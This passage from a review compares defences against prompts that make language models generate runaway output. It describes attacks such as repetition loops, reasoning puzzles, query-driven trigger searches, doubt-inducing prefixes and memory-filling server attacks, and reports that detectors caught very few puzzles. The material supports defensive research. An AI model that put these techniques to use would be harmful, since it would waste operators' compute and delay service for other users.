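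A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of resistance. Some models also wrote thousands of tokens after refusing. Feiglin and colleagues suggest that the models differ because some developers rewarded brevity in training and others rewarded thoroughness. That is plausible, but they could observe only the models' replies, not their training.

One measurement suggests that susceptibility can change from one generation of models to the next. The lengths of models' replies to the same prompts had a correlation of about 0.7 between the two Llama models but only 0.23 between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The two Gemma models also differed in size, so the new training may not be the only cause.

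Feiglin and colleagues then added a sentence to every prompt reminding the model to be concise. Without any training on triggers, this shortened replies to most kinds of trigger, especially role-play and requests for endless text. It also mostly stopped models from promising a short version and then writing thousands of tokens. But it did little against requests whose answers break into unusually many tokens, and GPT-5 still wrote long replies.

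The reminder was also costly on ordinary prompts, as the next table shows.

| Model | Average tokens, without → with reminder | Full answers, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93% → 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78% → 33% |

Where models stopped giving full answers, they mostly gave partial ones instead. Gemini's replies shrank by 92%, but measuring length alone would overstate how well the defence worked. GPT-5's replies lost no quality but shrank the least. Training on triggers would be worthwhile only if it improved on this trade-off between length and quality.

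In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of the same sort. They wrote a set of natural-sounding requests for impractical and pointless tasks, then used several language-model agents to expand it. The requests consistently caused a wide range of commercial and open models to produce excessive output. Existing defences had significant limitations against these requests.

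The requests were more effective when combined with jailbreaks. Jailbreaks work mainly by overcoming refusals, so refusals had presumably been limiting the output. If so, part of released models' resistance to these requests is only as strong as their resistance to jailbreaks. A model that has learned to give a short, useful answer might keep more of its resistance under a jailbreak than one that has learned to refuse, but *NaturalSloth* did not compare the two.

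### Puzzles for reasoning models

Liu and colleagues tested their *ReasoningBomb* puzzles on ten models, including three commercial reasoning models. The table gives the average number of tokens per reply, counting both reasoning and answer. Ranges cover three versions of the attack that differ in their limits on prompt length.

| Input | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
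| Competition mathematics | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| Optimised gibberish (Engorgio) | 276–298 | 256–262 | 783–815 |
| Long machine-refined requests (AutoDoS) | 32,285 | 8,460 | 18,684 |
| Puzzles by an untrained model | 19,328 | 4,785 | 15,580 |
| Puzzles by the trained attacker | 19,015–28,137 | 6,452–9,746 | 20,930–21,646 |

Claude and GPT-5 wrote less in response to the gibberish than to a short factual question. Finding such strings requires a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for these models, so the strings must have come from a search on some other model. The short responses may not show strong resistance, because strings found on one model often fail on another.

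The puzzles worked on all three models. Measured against reply length on legitimate competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 was the most affected. The trained attacker's puzzles made its replies about three to four times as long, compared with two to three times for Claude and just under two for Gemini. GPT-5 wrote far less than the others on the puzzles, but it reasons more briefly in general and also wrote far less on the mathematics, so its shorter replies are not evidence of protection.

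An attacker hardly needs special training to write such puzzles. When an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was asked for difficult puzzles, the ones it wrote drew about as many tokens from Claude as those from the weakest version of the trained attacker. A defence that covers only the output of one attack program would therefore miss puzzles that anyone could get just by asking an ordinary model.

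Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the puzzles. One detector combined a test for unnatural text with GPT-4o's judgement of whether the prompt was trying to cause excessive reasoning. It flagged all the gibberish and all the long machine-refined requests, but only 0.2% of the puzzles. Adding a second detector, in which GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the reply, raised the share of puzzles flagged to 1.6%. Together, the two detectors also flagged 1.1% of ordinary competition problems, so they could barely distinguish these from the puzzles. The test used an open model, Qwen3 32B, and the researchers' own detectors, so the figures don't directly measure how well commercial services' filters work.

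Another result is more encouraging for adversarial training. To speed up their search, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how long a model would reason, using only the model's internal state after it had read the puzzle. On puzzles the network had not seen in training, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.56. The correlation was about the same between the predictions and the lengths of a different model's replies.

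A correlation of 0.56 explains about a third of the variation in length, so before the model writes a word, its internal state already contains some information about how long its reasoning will be. This holds even when GPT-4o does not flag the prompt as suspicious. Adversarial training could perhaps build on this signal, but the network learned only to predict length, and long replies are not necessarily wasteful. Liu and colleagues also excluded replies that hit the cap from this test, and those matter most to a defender.

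### Searches aimed at the model itself

The gibberish in those tests failed on models it was not made for. *ThinkTrap* targets the commercial model directly in its search. Its program sends a prompt of 20 tokens and uses only the length of the reply to choose the next prompts. The paper tested eight models and capped replies at 4,096 tokens. The models whose sizes were public had between 3 and 671 billion parameters.

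For four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search needed only 10,000 output tokens to find a prompt that reached the cap. The others took up to 100,000. At the prices of the time, a successful search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-o4. By this measure, these models had no useful resistance to a fresh search.

A cap of 4,096 tokens is low for a reasoning model. In the *ReasoningBomb* tests, DeepSeek R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on harmless reasoning questions, so a reply that reaches the cap could be ordinary reasoning rather than runaway output. The result for Llama 3.2, a small model that does not reason before answering, is better evidence that the search had disrupted the model's normal stopping behavior.

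*ThinkTrap* failed against Llama 2 and several other early models. The paper attributes this to their inability to write long replies, but Llama 2 averaged more than 3,000 tokens on the repetition requests from Gao and colleagues, and searches that used its gradients made it write far more. More likely, *ThinkTrap*'s search did not suit the older models. The failure therefore does not show that they were resistant or that newer models have become easier to attack.

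Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, use a program to search for a prefix that makes a model overthink. The model opens its reply with a short expression of doubt, then keeps returning to it. The prefix lengthened replies by a factor of up to 31.5 when the search used the model's gradients, and up to 18.5 when it could only send queries. The 31.5-fold increase came from a set of school mathematics problems, where normal replies are fairly short and a large multiple is easier to reach.

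Their analysis suggests two places where training could intervene. Let $q$ be the probability that the reply opens with the doubtful phrase, and let $h_{\max}$ be the highest stopping probability at any later point before the reply ends. As long as $1/h_{\max}$ fits within the output cap, their theorem implies that the average reply length is at least

$$\frac{q}{2\,h_{\max}}.$$

If the model opens with doubt half the time and its stopping probability never exceeds 0.0001, replies average at least 2,500 tokens. A defender could lower $q$ by training the model not to open with doubt, but a new search might find another phrase. Training the model to stop once it has begun to doubt itself raises $h_{\max}$ and would help whichever phrase the attacker chose. The bound guarantees long replies only if the stopping probability stays low throughout, and training examples that begin in the middle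 of a doubtful passage and end soon afterwards would directly target that condition. Miao and colleagues did not test such training.

### Whether resistance extends across families

None of these studies tested repeated tokens, plain requests and reasoning puzzles on the same model, so this comparison combines results from different studies. The limited evidence suggests that resistance to one family of triggers is a poor predictor of resistance to the others. GPT-3.5 avoided repetition but counted until it hit the cap. GPT-5 wrote the least of three commercial models on reasoning puzzles but was among the models most willing to attempt a request for a very large amount of text. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in these tests, and newer models may behave differently.

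Differences in model size do not seem to explain much. *ThinkTrap* found no clear pattern between its smallest and largest models. *ReasoningBomb* tested DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which have the same size and started from the same base model, but R1 was trained extensively to reason before answering. On the puzzles with a 256-token limit, V3 wrote 4,148 tokens on average and R1 wrote 21,538. That training evidently made the output much longer, at least on puzzles. A developer who tests an ordinary chat model and then trains it to reason would need to test it again.

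Output caps make it hard to compare studies. A model that would write 20,000 tokens is recorded as writing 4,096 in *ThinkTrap* and 5,000 in *BenchOverflow*, the same as one that would have stopped just past the limit. For this reason, *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* proposes testing attacks through the same interface and with the same measures. Even then, token counts do not show how much a service slows down, since Wang and colleagues found that modern serving software can largely isolate ordinary users from other people's long replies.

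Hidden filters mainly affect tests of commercial services, because researchers can run open models themselves without a filter. With open models, researchers could also compare versions of one model saved before and after each training stage, which would reveal much more about training. Hammouri and colleagues came close to this when they compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, but fine-tuning changes many things at once. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a developer would have to release two versions that differ only in whether their training data contained triggers.

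## What training costs, and how it compares with limits outside the model

Serving software can limit a model's output without retraining the model. It can cut off replies, detect loops, penalise repeated text during generation, or delay requests from heavy users. Some of these controls, such as a cap on reply length, guarantee a limit on output, which training cannot do.

### What each control guarantees

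Gu and colleagues distinguish hard enforcement, which sets an upper bound on computation, from learned length control, which only lowers the typical amount. An output cap of 2,048 tokens is hard enforcement because it limits the reply to any prompt to 2,048 passes through the model. Training a model to write less is learned length control. One such method in their survey shortened reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. But like adversarial training, it sets no upper bound, so a new prompt could still make the model write 20,000 tokens.

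| Control | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Output cap | No reply is longer than the cap |
| Loop detector that ends the reply | No exact loop continues past the point of detection |
| Repetition penalty that keeps growing | The model leaves an exact loop, but may go on writing |
| Adversarial training, or training for brevity | Nothing about any single reply |
| Instruction to be brief | Nothing about any single reply |

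The reminder to be concise that Feiglin and colleagues added to prompts belongs in the last row.

A cap also works without classifying requests as malicious or legitimate, which a detector must do. *ReasoningBomb*'s puzzles got past the detectors in its tests almost every time. Gu and colleagues point out that attackers can keep searching for a detector's mistakes, whereas the harm from a cap depends on where the operator sets it. That harm falls on legitimate users whose replies are long.

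A cap on output tokens limits only a single reply. An agent that calls the model 50 times during a task can stay within a cap of 2,048 tokens each time and still write 102,400 tokens, so the operator also needs a limit on the task's total.

### What caps cut off

Cutting a reply short can damage it badly. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tested this on ordinary answers from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Answers cut to about half their length scored 6.46 for quality, and removing the unfinished last sentence raised the score to 6.82. The paper's own method, which prompts the model for a short answer and checks that the text is complete before stopping, scored 8.04 with the same reduction in length. Without its safeguards, the method's stopping rule left 59% of replies incomplete, and some of them omitted things the user had asked for.

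A length cap meant to stop runaway output does much less harm overall, because most replies never reach it. But the few legitimate replies that do will be cut off, and a reasoning model may return no answer if it is still reasoning at the limit.

Raising the cap does not necessarily allow those answers to finish. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and most of the replies that had exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one. For that model, a 32,000-token cap prevented few correct answers. Larger models may benefit more from a higher cap.

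Many caps are also higher than they need to be. Gu and colleagues cite a study of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. When a trigger makes a model fill its cap, output grows by a factor of roughly the cap divided by the ordinary reply length. Halving an unnecessarily high cap halves the effect of every such trigger, including undiscovered ones.

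### Detecting and penalising loops

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, count a loop when a passage of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the copies together cover at least 60 tokens. They used this rule to measure loops, but serving software could also apply it during generation and end the reply when it finds one. The software would stop a repeated ten-token sentence after six copies, and a repeated 400-token passage, the longest their detector looks for, after 2,000 tokens. It would miss replies that count upwards or change a word each time, and it would cut off a reply to a user who wanted 50 copies of a label.

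A repetition penalty acts earlier, by lowering the scores of tokens that would continue a repetition. Penalties of a fixed size often fail. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the software cannot leave a loop whose next token has a probability of 0.9 or more. Subtracting a fixed amount $D$ from that token's score only raises the probability at which the loop is certain to be locked, to

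$$\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+D\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $D=1$ this is 0.961, and with $D=3$ it is 0.9945. Because each repetition makes the next more likely, many loops eventually pass even the higher figure. To be sure of ending them, the penalty has to keep growing.

DRY, a widely used penalty, grows with the length of the repeated passage. If the last $m$ tokens match an earlier passage, DRY subtracts $0.8\times1.75^{\,m-2}$ from the score of the token that followed that passage. It restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. Structured data such as JSON has one of these every few tokens, which keeps the penalty small. In a test on eleven models, DRY failed to unlock 61% of locked loops when these marks were six tokens apart, but only 0.2% when they were eight apart.

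Structured data is also where loops are most common. With default settings and no attacker, Qwen3 4B looped on 21% of structured prompts and 0% of prompts for prose, while Llama 3.1 8B looped on 16% and 7%.

Chen and Wang added a term based on how often the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. The term triples with each further occurrence, and line breaks and colons do not reset it. The table combines 1,800 structured replies, each limited to 3,000 tokens, from five models. The last two columns cover only Qwen3 4B, which had to repeat a text exactly in the copying tasks.

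| Penalty | Replies with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit | Mathematics accuracy | Copying tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 79% |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 18% |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 11% |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 48% |

DRY lowered accuracy by 14.2 points because mathematical solutions often reuse the same expressions. In one solution, Qwen derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ and then gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its answer. The count term alone avoided this loss and still ended all but one of the loops before the limit. The count term's main disadvantage is that it interferes with copying the user asked for.

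For exact loops, the count term is probably a better defence than training. It works on any word in any language, whether or not the repeated passage resembles a training example. But it does nothing about counting, long articles or reasoning puzzles, and a model that leaves a loop may start to ramble instead of stopping. Chen and Wang tested it on ordinary prompts, so an attacker who knows about the penalty might find output that avoids it.

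### Making heavy users wait

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine scheduling with pressure to stop. After each request, their system compares its running time, memory use, processor use and length with those of normal requests. Each user has a score, which falls after an abnormal request, and users with higher scores go first. The score also sets the length at which the system starts to raise the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token:

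$$L_u=L_{\min}+\frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min}).$$

$S_u$ is the user's current score, $S_0$ the starting score, $L_{\max}$ the output cap, and $L_{\min}$ twice the average length of normal replies. Suppose normal replies average 300 tokens and the cap is 4,096. For a user whose score has fallen by half, the restriction would begin at 2,348 tokens. A new user has the full score and can get replies up to the cap, so an attacker can escape the restriction by opening new accounts.

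Gu and colleagues list *PD3F* under hard enforcement, but its individual limit only makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token more likely. The fixed bound in the experiments came from the ordinary cap of 4,096 tokens.

Under one attack, *PD3F* raised the number of legitimate requests completed per second by nearly 500% compared with serving requests in order of arrival, and by about 200% compared with taking users in turn. However, the server in these tests handled one request at a time, so everyone had to wait for each long reply to finish. A modern server handles many requests together, which removes much of that problem without *PD3F*.

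The effect on ordinary service was mostly small. Without an attack, five of the six models completed between 5% fewer and 24% more requests per second than when they served requests in order. Llama 70B slowed by about 40%, from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per second, which is a large loss for a defence that is supposed to leave normal traffic alone.

Another option is to screen prompts before they reach the model. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with known attacks, searches it for known attack strings, and uses a language model to judge whatever remains. When a trigger gets through, the system isolates the part responsible and adds it to its collection. Adversarial training also incorporates new attacks, but it does so by changing the model. On four types of attack, SHIELD's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was between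 95 and 100 out of 100. None of the four consisted of short reasoning puzzles, which have been the hardest for detectors. The judging model takes 1.6 seconds per prompt, and a trigger it misses can still make the protected model's response run to the output cap.

### What training for shorter replies costs

Nobody appears to have measured how training on denial-of-service triggers affects a text generator's legitimate long replies. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models trained to be brief on ordinary problems. How much performance they lose depends heavily on the training method.

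*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of penalising length. A penalty on the whole reply reduced the average length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146, with accuracy slightly above the original model's. A fixed penalty on every reasoning step gave the shortest replies but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on difficult competition problems. A penalty that adapted to each step gave the highest accuracy of all the versions, 46.5%, with replies averaging 4,367 tokens.

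*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also reports that simply adding a length penalty often makes models less accurate. One common reward is $1-\gamma l$ for a correct reply of $l$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. With $\gamma=0.00005$, a correct reply of 1,000 tokens scores 0.95 and one of 10,000 scores 0.5, even if its problem required that length. The paper calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty.

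*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, disputes that simple length penalties are what reduce reasoning ability. Its training gives no reward for replies cut off for being too long, which is about the simplest penalty possible, and improves other parts of the reinforcement learning. Output length fell by more than 70%, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods for shortening replies. The loss of reasoning ability is therefore avoidable, at least on the kinds of problem tested.

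Some methods that protect accuracy would still let an attacker cause long replies. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes the length penalty for correct answers to hard problems, and applies it only as a reply approaches the token limit. Replies that the limit cuts off always receive the full penalty. If the limit were 32,000 tokens and the penalty began at 28,000, a 27,000-token reply to a puzzle would incur no penalty. The training would discourage replies that reach the limit, but not most of the overthinking that puzzles cause.

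A cap set too low is also easier to correct than a training mistake. The operator can see in the logs which replies reached the cap and can raise it in minutes. If training makes a model too brief, its answers may omit useful detail without producing an error, and fixing this takes another round of training.

### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers. Ordinary replies average 300 tokens, and a trigger succeeds with probability $p$. When it succeeds, the reply fills the cap of $C$ tokens. When it fails, the reply has the ordinary length. The mean reply to the trigger is then

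$$pC+300\,(1-p).$$

Without adversarial training, the trigger works 60% of the time. Training reduces this to 3%, but an attacker who searches again against the trained model finds triggers that work 60% of the time.

| Defence | Mean reply to the original trigger | Mean reply after the new search |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 16,384, no training | 9,950 tokens | 9,950 tokens |
| Cap of 16,384, with training | 780 tokens | 9,950 tokens |
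| Cap of 2,048, no training | 1,350 tokens | 1,350 tokens |
| Cap of 2,048, with training | 350 tokens | 1,350 tokens |

Training does better than the low cap against the original trigger, and the two together bring the mean reply length almost down to the ordinary length. Training alone matches the low cap only if it keeps the success rate below about 6.5%. The new search probably wouldn't restore the rate to 60%, since several rounds of training with new attacks made jailbreaks harder to find. But even at 20%, the trained model's replies would average about 3,520 tokens under the high cap.

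The table omits the harm to legitimate users. If 2% of ordinary requests need more than 2,048 tokens, the low cap cuts off 20 replies in every 1,000, while good training might damage none of them.

A token cap is also less effective for a reasoning model, because legitimate problems can need long outputs. If some need 30,000 tokens, the operator might set the cap at 32,000, and a puzzle that makes the model generate 20,000 tokens would never reach it. Lowering the cap enough to stop the puzzle would also cut off the legitimate work, whereas training could in principle teach the model to tell them apart. Successful training would therefore add the most for reasoning models, though the evidence that it would work is also weakest for them.

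### How much harm is left to prevent

The case for training also depends on how much long replies harm other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang and colleagues measured small delays on a server with spare memory and attributed the small size of those delays to modern batching. On a server that works on 16 requests at once, a runaway reply occupies one place while the other 15 continue to serve new requests. According to their analysis, if the attacker's prompt takes 100 milliseconds to process, the attacking request then adds at most about 6 milliseconds to another user's average wait for a first token, regardless of the length of the attacker's reply.

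The protection fails when memory runs out. For every running request, the server stores data about all the text so far, and this data grows with each token. Once the memory is full, new requests wait behind the first one that does not fit, even if they are small enough to fit themselves. The server may also have to interrupt replies and later redo some of their computation. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze to keep a server in this state.

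The table shows the average number of seconds that ordinary users waited for their first token. ExtendAttack is an earlier attack that prolongs reasoning.

| Attack | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Optimised gibberish (Engorgio) | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Repetition loops (*LoopLLM*) | 1.80 | 3.46 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 |
| Fill and Squeeze, with plain requests | 11.05 | 97.83 |

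Fill and Squeeze caused by far the longest waits, but the loops also made users wait 12 to 27 times as long as normal. Wang and colleagues' claim that older attacks are largely ineffective therefore holds only while the server has spare memory. It also depends on the serving software. On SGLang, which reserves memory for output in advance, loops alone made Gemma's users wait 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze.

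Training could help here, because a reply that ends sooner releases its memory sooner, but it could not stop an attacker from filling the memory with long documents or legitimate-looking requests for long output. Changes to the server address the problem more directly. The operator can limit how much memory each customer may occupy, let small requests go ahead of a large one that does not fit, or share capacity fairly among users. Wang and colleagues warn that strict fairness can starve legitimate users with long documents, and that limits on individual accounts do little against an attacker who has many accounts.

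Length limits worked well in one of their tests. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt and reply together, and none of four attacks, including Fill and Squeeze, lengthened the wait for a first token. The limit may not fully explain this result, because they also observed that this model tends to end its replies earlier than the others. They still reject hard limits as a long-term solution because customers increasingly want models to handle very long texts.

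Training prevents little additional delay on a server with enough memory and sensible limits. It could still save the computation spent on unnecessary tokens, which matters most to free and flat-rate services, where the attacker does not pay for the output. It could also help people who set off a loop by accident, because a model that has learned to stop properly can give them a usable reply instead of one cut off by a cap.
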